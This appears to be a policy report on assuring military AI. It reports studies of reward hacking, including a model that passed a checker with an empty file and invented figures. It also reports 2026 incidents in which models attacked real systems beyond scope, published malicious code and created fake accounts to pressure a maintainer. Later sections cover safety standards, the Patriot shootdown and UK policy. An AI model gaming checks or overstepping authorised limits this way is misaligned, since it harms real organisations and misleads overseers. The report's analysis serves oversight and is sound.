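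Training seems to affect how often models exploit shortcuts. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 somewhat older models on multi-step data tasks with natural shortcuts. The rate at which models took them ranged from 0 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9 percent for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which shares R1-Zero's basic design and initial training but had much less reinforcement learning afterward, had a rate of 0.6 percent. This suggests that reinforcement learning contributes to the behavior, but doesn't establish it as the cause, because the two models' later training also differed in other ways.

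In one of these runs, which has a close parallel in acquisition, DeepSeek-R1-Zero had to build a predictive model and report its performance. It read the checking program, which looked for a model file and three performance figures but never opened the file. It then passed by submitting an empty file with plausible invented figures. Thaman caught this by recomputing the results on hidden data. Better test design clearly helps, since closing off such shortcuts cut exploits by 88 percent without reducing the share of tasks that the models completed correctly.

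It does not remove the tendency, however. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) blocked the network, removed the answers from the computer, and gave nine coding models 20 difficult repair tasks, three times each. Nearly every model still searched for the answer at some point, mostly on the hardest tasks. Roth et al. and Thaman also found more hacking on harder tasks. Testing a system only on problems it can solve honestly may therefore give too favorable a picture.

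### Anthropic's 2026 incidents

The studies above took place in closed environments, but in 2026 several models took harmful actions against real organizations during tests. On 30 July the AI company Anthropic disclosed three such incidents, which it had found by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It later found a fourth, and a search of roughly 481 million records revealed no others of similar severity.

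Each incident began with a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model must break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. The instructions did not specify which systems the model was allowed to attack. They stated that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open. In the case that worried Anthropic most, its Claude Mythos 5 model published malicious software in a public code library and used a password it obtained that way to enter a security company's database. In another case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the exercise's fictional target. In its reasoning, the model correctly identified the company as real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

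Anthropic at first attributed the incidents mainly to operational failures, because the models' reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September 2026, Anthropic revised that view and concluded that the models had shown two kinds of misalignment. One was recklessness, and the other was biased reasoning, a tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way allowed the task to continue.

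The experiments behind this conclusion are more informative than the models' own explanations. Researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the evidence from the incident one piece at a time. The copies classified 79 percent of it as coming from real systems, while the model's reasoning during the incident had clearly done so about 1 percent of the time. The researchers also restarted the run just before the model committed to its plan and added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs whose reasoning acknowledged that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 percent, but the share that took unauthorized actions stayed at about 45 percent.

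Bluntly telling the model that a particular system was live on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route. The model also stopped 90 percent of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope was the last thing it received, but 40 percent of the time when the reminder came three steps earlier.

Anthropic's pre-release tests had not revealed misalignment this severe. The company acknowledged that it had never run a cybersecurity exercise that mixed signs of simulation and reality and had no permitted solution. The base's test range has the same gap when no harmless aircraft are on it. Repeating the old exercises would probably not have helped. Anthropic has since added such an exercise. In simulated versions, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80 percent of the time, compared with roughly 30 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and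 Mythos 5.1.

The incidents are limited evidence. According to Anthropic, the models never pursued goals beyond the exercise, coordinated with other agents or tried to hide what they had done. The instructions also contributed to the behavior, since they were wrong about the internet and didn't specify permitted targets. But incomplete instructions don't fully explain it, because Mythos 5 kept going in many runs after researchers had supplied much of the missing information.

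### What the UK institute found

On 28 July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, discovered an incident in its own testing. It had run one cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models, and in 10 of those runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the 10 to Mythos 5, which AISI ran 43 times. AISI's testers had deliberately turned on internet access, unlike in Anthropic's cases, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In both sets of tests, the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks had been deliberately turned off.

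In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI's October summary of its inquiry, reports that no real-world harm resulted (AISI, 2026).

Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the incident in a simulator and edited the model's summary of its earlier work. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four of these additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked directly, that an attack would be out of scope and would harm someone. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. Adding a section that explicitly ordered it not to attack reduced this to 3 of 25 runs.

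This gap between answers and actions matters for testing, because Mythos 5 would have scored well on a questionnaire about the rules. Five of the other six models in the comparison showed a similar gap, though for three of them it mostly disappeared when the researchers changed the question slightly.

The team then built 100 simulated scenarios to see how common the behavior was. In each, they gave a model an exercise with a permitted target and checked whether it tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

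| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason in its reasoning for not going ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
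| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Of the two zeros at the bottom, Opus 5.5's is more reassuring. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected practical difficulties, so it might well attack where doing so was easier. Opus 5.5 mostly held back because of concerns about scope or harm. If its 300 runs without an attack were independent, the rule of three would put its attack rate below 1 percent. But the runs were three repetitions of each of 100 scenarios, and counting only the scenarios raises the bound to about 3 percent.

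Test awareness makes even that bound uncertain. The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. It came up far more often in the reasoning of the newer Anthropic models, which attacked much less, so Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether those models were better aligned or just better at recognizing the test. GPT-6 Astra's 32 percent may overstate what it would do on a real network, because in 89 percent of runs its reasoning correctly described the results from its software tools as fabricated.

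A model can also mistake a real setting for a simulated one in ordinary use. OpenAI found signs of simulation awareness in 0.76 percent of its internal traffic, where the work was real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend that evaluators count harmful behavior as important evidence even when the model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated. This seems right, given that Mythos 5 attacked real targets while its reasoning described them as part of an exercise.

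Nobody has established the cause. The AISI researchers suspect that training rewarded models for finishing tasks even when their reasoning was faulty, but they had little information about the training. Anthropic, which had that information, found that biased reasoning did not become more common during reinforcement learning and that more alignment training reduced the problem.

These results also come from cybersecurity exercises, which may elicit a model's worst behavior. In April 2026, *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues) tested whether four frontier models followed their intended goals and found no confirmed sabotage.

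### What carries over to weapons

The arithmetic of test range conditions and sample sizes applies to any weapon, but the percentages from the language model studies don't. An interceptor drone has few possible actions. It can't search a computer for the answers or create a fake account, and its targeting policy produces no chain of thought that could explain away evidence. Drones can still respond to quirks of the test range, but the kind of test awareness AISI measured is mainly a concern for military systems built on language models, such as planning assistants and cyber agents. The Pentagon's manual for testing AI excludes language model systems for now, along with reinforcement learning.

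Military use of cyber agents may resemble the 2026 incidents more than commercial use does. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack. A military unit might give that instruction, and would have to remove or loosen the safeguards that block attacks in commercial products. Directive 3000.09 does not cover cyber capabilities, so its senior review would not examine such an agent's objective.

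A military order would normally state which targets are permitted, which removes one weakness of Anthropic's exercises. But the experiment with reminders suggests that stating the limits once, at the start of a long task, may not be enough. Software that blocks forbidden actions is a better safeguard than repeating the limits, provided it does not rely on the agent's own account of its actions. Anthropic found that its new live blocking monitors reliably caught the behavior in its incidents. Its monitors that reviewed the model's reasoning afterward would have missed the Mythos 5 case, because they took that reasoning as evidence that the environment was simulated.

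The experimental method may be the most useful thing to borrow. Both investigations changed only one piece of information and checked whether the model's actions changed. Testers could do the same with the interceptors by replaying a raid in which one aircraft keeps its flight path but now transmits a friendly identification signal. If the drones attack it either way, the signal has no effect on their choice of targets. Testers could find this out in a few dozen simulated raids without seeing the reward. They would learn only about the cues they had thought to change, so a medical helicopter with a broken transponder would need its own trial.

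## Do safety engineering, requirements writing and legal review catch wrong objectives?

Weapons programs also involve safety engineers, officials who write requirements, and lawyers, any of whom might notice a misspecified objective before the weapon reaches a test range. Safety engineers have the best chance because they work back from the harm a system could do to its causes, so they can find a danger even in a system that meets its requirements.

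### Hazards under Military Standard 882E

*System safety* is the engineering discipline of working out how a system could hurt people or destroy property, then reducing the risk. US military programs take their method from the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as Military Standard 882E. Contractors must follow the standard when their contracts require it.

Under the standard, a *mishap* is an event that causes unintentional death, injury or damage, and a *hazard* is a condition that could lead to one. Neither definition requires a malfunction. Policy B, the hypothetical drone policy that shot down four harmless aircraft, is therefore a hazard even though it does what its reward encouraged. Safety engineers don't have to decide whether it counts as a "failure", which is unclear under Directive 3000.09.

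Engineers list the hazards, rate the severity and probability of each possible mishap, choose ways to reduce the risk, and check that those measures work. They rate the severity of any mishap that could kill someone as "catastrophic". An official must formally accept any remaining risk before the program exposes anyone to it.

Suppose, as before, that a harmless aircraft crosses the zone in one raid out of 50 and Policy B always shoots it down. On the standard's example scale, a 2 percent chance is "probable", and a probable catastrophe is a high risk. To lower the rating to "serious", the program would have to reduce the chance to below 1 in 1,000 per raid. A "medium" rating would require a chance below 1 in a million. By the rule of three, showing that through testing alone would take about 3 million raids in which no harmless aircraft is shot down.

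The Department of Defense accepts that engineers can't estimate software's failure rate from past data the way they can for hardware. Engineers instead combine the severity of a possible accident with a *software control category*, which describes how much control the software has and whether anything could intervene. Together these set the *level of rigor*, or how much analysis and testing the program must do. The table shows the levels for software that could contribute to a death, with invented examples.

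| Software control category | Example | What the program must analyze |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | Drones fire, and nothing can step in to prevent a mishap | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Semi-autonomous | Drones fire, but an independent safeguard has time to stop them | Requirements, architecture, design and code |
| Redundant fault tolerant | A person must complete each shot, and independent backups exist | Requirements, architecture and design |
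| Influential | Software gives a planner information to weigh | Requirements and architecture |
| No safety impact | Software schedules the cleaning of hangars | Nothing further |

All but the last category also call for in-depth safety testing and, more importantly, analysis of the requirements, so somebody on the drone program would have to examine the requirement that counts every aircraft as a target. The table also covers some planning software that Directive 3000.09 may leave out because it isn't a weapon.

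If the program skips this work on the drones, it must record the software's contribution as a high risk. The program manager then has to either pay for the work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk, and the risk can be accepted only if a representative of the system's users agrees. Ethics advisers have no comparable leverage. The process also has a named official decide how much danger to bystanders is tolerable, which the engineers would otherwise decide when they choose a penalty in the reward function.

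### Does a flawed requirement count as a cause?

The Department of Defense defines a causal factor as one or several "mechanisms that trigger the hazard", which is broad enough to include a bad requirement. Its detailed hazard analyses cover "design errors or defects" as well as breakdowns.

An optional appendix on rating software causes is less helpful. Its criteria for high, serious and medium risk all concern defects in how programmers designed or implemented the software. It mentions hazardous requirements only under low risk, and only where the programmers wrote safe code despite them. No entry covers the drones' case, in which engineers faithfully carried out a hazardous requirement. A sensible analyst would call the result a design defect and rate it high risk, but one who defines a defect as a departure from the requirement would find none.

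Level of rigor has a similar weakness, because it is meant to provide confidence that software "will perform as required". More rigor could therefore produce strong evidence that Policy B destroys everything in the zone.

The standard counts data as part of software, so it covers the drones' learned weights, but a reviewer would learn very little from reading millions of them. Although the reward function is much easier to read, it runs only during training and never on the drone, so a program's managers could argue that it isn't part of the software used in the system.

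The most useful provision is Task 203, the System Requirements Hazard Analysis. Under this task, the contractor determines what the design must do to remove or reduce each hazard, then adds those requirements to the software specifications. Under Task 204, engineers check that the requirements reached the detailed specifications. If they treated the reward as one of those specifications, they would have to show that its points reflected the requirement to spare harmless aircraft. But both tasks are optional, and each applies only if the contract names it.

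The standard also ranks remedies. Changing the design to eliminate the hazard is best, followed by reducing the risk through design, adding engineered safeguards, and providing warnings. Procedures and training come last, and programs should avoid relying on them alone when a mishap could be catastrophic. A program would therefore find it hard to justify addressing Policy B only by promising to keep friendly aircraft away, although the officials conducting the senior review might accept that promise as part of the concept of employment.

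### Civilian harm and AI in newer guidance

The Pentagon issued Change 1 to the standard on 27 September 2023. According to Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, the change added civilian harm to the definitions and to the examples of requirements that a program should identify. A team that has to consider civilian harm at the start is more likely to ask who flies near the base. The plan behind the change also called for features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch, but Hales's list of changes does not include them.

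A working group later found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, reported that a new edition, 882F, would follow only if the group recommended it and a higher council approved it. 882F does not seem to have been published, since a Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement dated 1 May still cites 882E.

Guidance on AI is developing separately. DeLuca and Vega also described a planned online course to teach safety engineers how to evaluate AI, based partly on guidance about level of rigor for machine learning. Engineers trained to read a reward function would still need the contractor to provide it, which a course can't require.

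### Leveson's case against looking for broken parts

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, has long argued that most accidents involving software come from flawed requirements rather than coding mistakes. Software usually carries out its instructions and doesn't wear out like a valve, so when it contributes to an accident, the people who wrote the instructions have often left something out or assumed something false.

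The word "most" is hard to confirm because investigators classify causes differently and can describe many coding errors as unclear requirements, but the weaker claim is enough here. Leveson argues in *STPA Handbook* that accidents can come from unsafe interactions between components even when no component has failed. A hazard analysis that looks only for failed components would miss such accidents.

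Her alternative is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts first list the losses that matter, such as the deaths of bystanders or the destruction of the base. They then draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system and what feedback comes back. Next, they go through each command and consider how it could be unsafe. For the drones' command to fire, they might write:

| How the command could be unsafe | Example |
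|---|---|
| The system doesn't give it when needed | An attacker crosses the zone and no drone fires |
| The system gives it when it shouldn't | A drone fires at a medical helicopter |
| The system gives it too early, too late or out of order | A drone fires before its identification check finishes |
| The action stops too soon or lasts too long | An interceptor keeps chasing an aircraft after the system identifies it as harmless |

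The first row describes the fleet that learns never to fire, which would pass the directive's check on risks to non-targets. The second row describes Policy B. Analysts can fill in both rows before anyone trains a model, and they don't need to know whether the cause will be a bad reward, a wrongly learned goal or a broken sensor.

They then work out what could cause each unsafe command. Leveson's book *Engineering a Safer World* treats this as a separate step. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, a presentation on her method, lists possible causes that include missing feedback, a flawed control algorithm, and a controller whose picture of the situation is incomplete or wrong. A reward that counts every aircraft would belong under flawed algorithms, because training turns the reward into the drones' rule for choosing targets. The analysts can turn their findings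 into constraints, such as a ban on firing until an independent check has confirmed that the target is not a harmless aircraft.

STPA can work alongside Standard 882E. A presentation from INCOSE, an international society of systems engineers, describes STPA as compliant with the standard and reports that it finds more accident scenarios than older techniques, though the presentation promotes the method, so its comparison warrants caution. But STPA doesn't produce the probabilities used in the standard's risk ratings. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021), an MIT thesis that Leveson supervised, suggests replacing probability with a measure of how well the safeguards work. That seems sensible for Policy B, where the chance of a shootdown depends mostly on whether a safeguard stops it.

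### The Patriot shootdown of a British Tornado

On 22 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, a US Army Patriot air defense battery in Kuwait shot down a Royal Air Force Tornado returning from a mission, killing both airmen. The battery's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the British board of inquiry, the Patriot crew complied with their rules of engagement when they fired in self-defense.

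The Patriot computer identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics. Its criteria were very broad because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide. The Tornado's flight profile met these criteria as it began to descend toward its base. The board considered that the broad criteria contributed to the accident and that much narrower ones, tailored to Iraq's known weapons, would have been appropriate.

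This is a real example of a system carrying out a badly specified rule. The Patriot did not learn the rule through training, but the mistake resembles the one in the drones' requirement because both definitions of a target included aircraft that nobody wanted to destroy.

A malfunction also contributed. The Tornado's *identification friend or foe* (IFF) equipment, which answers an electronic challenge from friendly forces, did not respond to the battery. The board concluded that the equipment had a fault unknown to the crew, most likely a power failure that gave no cockpit warning. A reply on the encrypted IFF channel would have prevented the classification and the launch.

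The shootdown therefore probably needed both a broad rule and a silent transponder. Neither would have been enough if the battery had been able to identify the aircraft in some other way, and the board named six more contributory factors that made this harder or made a launch more likely:

- **Rules of engagement:** they were not robust enough to protect a friendly aircraft that the system had misclassified.
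- **Firing doctrine and training:** crews learned to react quickly and trust the system. This crew had about a minute to decide, and waiting would probably have led the computer to reclassify the aircraft.
- **Isolation:** the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.
- **Patriot IFF procedures:** the battery had not loaded the codes for an unencrypted channel that all coalition aircraft used.
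- **Aircraft routing:** planners had not allowed for the positions of Patriot batteries.
- **Instructions to aircrew:** the guidance on flying without working IFF was misleading.

The ministry's summary doesn't rank these factors. In a statement to Parliament, defense minister Ivor Caplin (2004) named the wide criteria among several causes and said that no single one was to blame. Blaming only the specification or only the transponder would be too simple, because under a rule that treats silence as a sign of hostility, an ordinary electrical fault becomes a reason to fire.

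FlightGlobal (2004) reported two other incidents. A Patriot battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18C on 2 April, killing its pilot, and a US Air Force F-16 fired on a Patriot radar after the Patriot system targeted the jet. The British findings don't establish what caused either incident.

In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, reviewed the Patriot's wartime performance. It found that IFF had performed poorly and that the Patriot's largely automatic operation was a bad match for Iraq, where friendly flights vastly outnumbered missile attacks. It recommended giving operators more control, with changes to software, displays and training.

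The best criteria depend on the setting, as a calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose 1,000 friendly flights pass a battery for every hostile missile. Broad criteria match 99 percent of missiles and 1 in 1,000 friendly flights, so the battery gets about one false match for each true one. Narrower criteria match 95 percent of missiles and 1 in 10,000 friendly flights, which gives about one false match for every ten true ones, but they miss five times as many missiles. Broad criteria may be the right choice under heavy missile attack and the wrong one when many allied aircraft are flying, so someone has to revisit the choice for each war.

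The British changes mostly concerned aircraft and coordination. The Ministry of Defence reported that it was acting on recommendations to check each aircraft's IFF after takeoff, warn the cockpit if IFF failed, and coordinate airspace better. None of the recommendations it published would narrow the Patriot's criteria, which only the United States could change. The board wanted British liaison officers to follow up on American actions, but the summary doesn't record whether the US Army narrowed the criteria.

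### Mistakes made long before the battle

The engineers who programmed the criteria were probably far from Kuwait. In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024) argues that studies of military accidents neglect this earlier stage. According to one established theory, accidents are almost inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend closely on each other. Another emphasizes how well-run organizations prevent them. Ding looks instead at how the military acquires software, often from contractors who develop it with limited input from its users.

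This explains the Patriot's classification criteria well. A crew could not easily discover in one minute that the rule had been written to cover missiles from around the world. An experienced user involved in the design might have asked what else flies like those missiles. But the missing communications equipment and the unloaded codes were failures in the field, so better software development would not have removed all the causes.

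For the interceptor drones, Ding's argument is a reason to involve a base commander or an air traffic controller while engineers write the reward. Either could point out the medical helicopters in a few minutes. If a tester finds the mistake later, the program may have to retrain the fleet.

### Who writes the requirements now?

From 2003 to 2025, the Pentagon managed major requirements through the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS). The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, which has members from every service, "validated" requirements, which meant officially approving a stated need, not trying out a system with its users.

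In August 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth and his deputy, Steve Feinberg, ordered the Pentagon to dismantle the Joint Capabilities Integration and Development System (JCIDS) within 120 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Hegseth Cuts JCIDS in Move to Speed Weapons Development*. The services now determine their own requirements. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Ends JCIDS in Major Requirements Reform* reports that the Joint Requirements Oversight Council will stop validating those requirements and instead rank the joint force's "key operational problems". A new board, led by the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Deputy Secretary, ties funding to those priorities. The Office of the Secretary of War's *Reforming the Joint Requirements Process to Accelerate Fielding of Warfighting Capabilities* (2025), a memorandum of 7 November, presents the reform as a way to field new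 technology faster.

If the Army were buying the interceptor drones, it would now write and approve their requirement itself. This could help, because a service can correct its own document without waiting for a joint council. But it also means other services lose a chance to object. An Army team writing an air defense requirement may think mainly about attackers, while an Air Force or Navy officer would have good reason to ask about friendly aircraft, since an Army system shot down a British jet and a Navy jet in 2003.

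The change also weakens two of the checks on requirements. The Pentagon's 2021 memorandum on responsible AI called for the joint council's requirements, among others, to reflect the Pentagon's ethical principles, and its 2024 testing instruction lets the chief operational tester advise the council. Both still formally apply, but the council has less reason to examine a service's drone requirements now that it no longer approves them.

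Neither version of the process, as publicly described, assigns anyone to compare a training reward with the approved requirement. Officials normally approve the requirement before engineers write the reward, so even an excellent requirements review could fail to catch a faulty reward. The hazard tasks in Standard 882E come closest to providing this comparison, but they trace only safety requirements. They could miss a reward that made the drones waste ammunition without endangering anyone.

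A service could close the gap by requiring the contractor to link each part of the reward to a requirement, and each requirement to at least one part of the reward or a separate safeguard. For the drones, this would show that nothing was linked to the requirement covering harmless aircraft. It wouldn't help if the requirements omitted harmless aircraft, so a user would still have to review them.

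### What lawyers look for

*Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge*, from the US Military Academy's Lieber Institute, explains that Pentagon policy requires a legal review of all new or modified weapons. Many other countries carry out such reviews under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a protocol the United States has not ratified.

Lawyers check whether a specific rule bans the weapon, whether it would cause unnecessary suffering, and whether forces can direct it at a military target. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI and Legal Review of Weapons* describes the task as determining whether the weapon and its "intended functioning" are consistent with law and policy. A conventional shell usually functions much as intended. Under Policy B, the drones' actual functioning differs from what was intended, so a lawyer who had only a description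 of drones that destroy attackers would not be reviewing what the drones actually do.

A lawyer who knew about the four shootdowns would certainly raise them, but the drones might still pass the review. The review establishes whether forces *could* use the weapon lawfully, and they might be able to use Policy B over a remote area with no other aircraft. The lawyer could approve it with that restriction, although the base commander wanted a fleet that could operate around helicopters. A fleet that never fired would raise no concern about harming civilians, but it would not do what the commander wanted either.

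Lawyers also depend on others for the facts. Wood and Hamilton point out that the legal review, the senior review and testing all draw on the same evidence. If the drones flew only against attackers in testing, every reviewer would receive the same clean results. All three approvals would then share the test planner's mistake, even though they might look independent. Lawyers could reduce this risk by asking which aircraft flew in the tests, what earned points during training, and whether anyone had looked for unintended targets.

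The Lieber Institute warns against leaving responsible AI for a lawyer to check off at the end, and notes that the regulation it discusses requires only one legal review before fielding. It also argues that lawyers are not ethicists and that a senior Pentagon group should handle AI ethics. Such a group might help decide how much risk is acceptable, but it would need the same technical evidence to discover that the reward was wrong.

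### After a model is retrained

A review of a rifle remains useful because the rifle doesn't change much. *The Weapon That Changes After You Field It*, an article from Pump Court Chambers, a group of English barristers, argues that AI-enabled systems undermine the assumption that the weapon in service is the one reviewers assessed.

US policy requires legal review of modified weapons, but it is often unclear whether a software update counts as a modification. Adding a target category presumably counts, unlike changing a color on the drones' control screen. Retraining on last month's flights is harder to classify, because the drones' choices may change while the code and stated purpose stay the same. Wood and Hamilton warn that even small changes to a dataset or training process can alter behavior significantly, and that testing a model can take longer than developing the next version.

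Australia has a similar problem with AI that advises commanders. Its March 2026 defense AI policy commits the military to legal review at acquisition, but experts are still debating whether such systems need another review when someone updates, retrains or replaces the model, according to an article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development website. The article proposes a formal trigger for a new review while the system is in service.

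Requiring a full legal review after every retraining may keep a program's drones grounded for months after engineers discover Policy B's mistake and correct the reward. But without any review, a contractor could change the reward without a lawyer knowing. A reasonable compromise would be to require a full review for any change to the reward, the target categories or the permitted area, and a fixed set of tests for routine retraining. Those tests should include harmless aircraft, since retraining can change how the drones behave toward them even when the reward stays the same.

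### Advisers inside defense firms

In September 2026, Wood and Hamilton recommended instead that the United States and other NATO militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defense firms. The advisers would give input during development, at the company's discretion, so that review would be continuous rather than left to the end. They argue that if review starts late, a defect can force a firm to redo every version built on top of it.

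They also caution against cutting rules just to save time, and link to Ding's study as evidence that rules that seem unnecessary can come from past accidents. Their proposal fits Ding's diagnosis because it puts people who understand military operations beside the contractors who write the software. An operational adviser could look at the drones' reward and ask what happens when a medical helicopter crosses the zone. A legal adviser could tell the engineers which test results a later review will need.

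But the proposal gives the advisers no authority. Wood and Hamilton want to help companies without adding oversight, so a firm could decline to show the advisers the reward or ignore their objection to it. The formal reviewers might also be less careful if they knew an adviser had been present, even one who had never seen the training code. Requiring advisers to report serious concerns to the program manager would give the military a better chance of learning about Policy B, though firms might then be less willing to consult them.

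## How do the UK, NATO and international agreements divide ethics from assurance?

Like the Pentagon, the United Kingdom classes reliability as an ethical principle, but it makes one official responsible for AI ethics and another for safety. Its rules cover reinforcement learning, which the Pentagon's testing manual excludes for now, and they come closer to requiring a check of the training objective than the Pentagon's binding rules do. NATO's principles and the wider international agreements are far less detailed.

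### Separate owners for ethics and safety in the UK

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) sets out five ethical principles for military AI: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The Second Permanent Secretary, a senior civil servant, oversees the ethical framework, while the more senior Permanent Secretary is responsible for health, safety and environmental protection.

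The ministry also separates responsibility for ethics and safety within its main organizations. The heads of these organizations are "senior duty holders" for safety and choose the people who manage activities that could endanger life. Each organization also has an officer responsible for putting AI ethics into practice. A separate regulator, the Defence Safety Authority, sets and enforces safety rules.

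The policy gives a rough test for separating safety from ethics. Safety means ensuring that AI does not cause inadvertent harm, while ethics means ensuring that the ministry's use of AI fits its values and society's. By this test, Policy B, the hypothetical drone policy that shoots down harmless aircraft along with attackers, is a safety problem because nobody meant to hit the harmless ones.

But the policy doesn't apply the test consistently. It discusses unpredictable behavior in its chapter on safety, then includes "unintended military harms due to system unpredictability" under the ethical principle of bias and harm mitigation. Either official could reasonably claim the problem or assume that the other was handling it. Policy B doesn't fit either passage well, because anyone who has read its reward can fully predict its behavior.

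The policy also lists "unintended consequences and incentives" among the challenges of adopting AI. This item mainly refers to AI systems changing how people behave or affecting other systems, rather than to reward hacking. It doesn't mention the incentives that developers give the AI itself.

An ethics panel of military, academic and industry experts advised the ministry on the principles but had no decision-making power. Its computer scientists could presumably have explained the effects of a bad reward, but as of June 2022 the panel had not worked on the ministry's policies on AI safety or on lethal autonomous weapons, where a bad reward would do the most damage.

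### What Publication 936 requires

The detailed rules are in Joint Service Publication 936, the UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). It is meant to put the ethical principles into practice, but much of it concerns requirements, data, testing and safety. "Must" marks a compulsory step and "should" marks recommended good practice. A cover note softens even the compulsory steps by describing the publication as in many ways an "ideal end state". Teams that can't yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to do so.

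The publication covers reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, software that suggests courses of action to commanders, and some uses of large language models. The drones' targeting policy would therefore fall under its AI rules.

Publication 936's definition of "reliable" also covers misspecified objectives better than the 2022 policy's. The earlier test was whether a system fulfilled its intended design and deployment criteria, which Policy B arguably did. The new test is whether behavior "meets the intended outcomes within acceptable performance criteria", and no base commander intended to lose four harmless aircraft. A misspecified objective can therefore make a system unreliable, which the ministry classes as a breach of an ethical principle.

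Neither British document mentions misaligned behavior, reward functions or misspecified objectives by name. Several provisions in Publication 936 could still expose Policy B:

| What the ministry asks for | Compulsory? | Would it expose Policy B? |
|---|---|---|
| Identify everyone the system affects, including civilians | Yes | Yes, if the team thinks of people flying near the base |
| Involve users in development and testing | Yes | Probably, if a base commander or air traffic controller takes part |
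| Analyze the hazards that AI introduces | Yes | Yes, if the analysis covers what the drones may shoot at |
| Show that the training algorithm and data requirements meet the intent of the software requirement | Yes | Only if someone looks beyond the requirement's literal wording |
| Justify and document the measures used to optimize the design | No | Very likely, since the reward is one of those measures |
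| Demonstrate safe behavior on inputs outside the intended operating conditions | Yes | Yes, if the testers include harmless aircraft |

In ordinary software, engineers can trace each requirement to the code that implements it and back. The UK Ministry of Defence acknowledges that this is often impossible with machine learning, because no particular line of code corresponds to a learned behavior. Its provision on training algorithms therefore requires teams to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the "intent" of the requirement.

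Because of that word, a reviewer may ask what the commander wanted, even if the written requirement counts every aircraft as a target. However, the provision doesn't specify who must produce the demonstration or who judges it, and a busy team could settle for meeting the literal requirement.

The recommendation to justify optimization measures is more direct. If the drones' engineers had to explain in writing why destroying any object earned a point, somebody would probably notice the mistake. But the recommendation is only a "should", and the paragraph after it is mainly about overfitting. Making it compulsory for weapons would be a small change and probably the most useful one the ministry could make.

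The first row of the table gives one reason to treat the problem as ethical. The duty to identify everyone affected comes from the principle of human-centricity, not from the chapter on requirements. A team that carried out this duty carefully would list the crews and patients of medical helicopters before anyone wrote a reward function, while an engineer who started from a requirement about "objects" might never think of them.

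### Does one person sign for both?

Publication 936 requires an ethical risk assessment at the start of each project and whenever material changes might alter the risk. The project's risk rating determines who approves it. The Second Permanent Secretary, or in exceptional cases a minister, decides on critical risks. Major risks go to a defense-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments. The organization running the project can handle moderate and minor risks itself.

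The rating depends on *residual risk*, the risk that remains when the project's safeguards work as planned. This is reasonable for known dangers, but a team that expects no other air traffic has no reason to give the drones a high rating for accidental collisions or mistaken shootdowns. The ministry does give special attention to AI used in "kinetic effects", which would include interceptors.

The ministry has a separate process for safety. Safety-related AI needs evidence for a safety case, a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe, and must comply with the ministry's safety engineering standards where appropriate. Under the 2022 policy, the duty holder should accept a system only if satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to its risks.

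The drones could therefore need approval for ethical risk and separate acceptance for safety, and Publication 936 does not require one person to sign for both. The same person may still work on both, however. The UK Ministry of Defence recommends an Ethics Manager for large or ethically risky projects and suggests that someone already working on safety or quality may be the best fit. That person could check that the hazard analysis and the ethical assessment describe the same helicopter, but a mistaken assumption of theirs could then undermine both.

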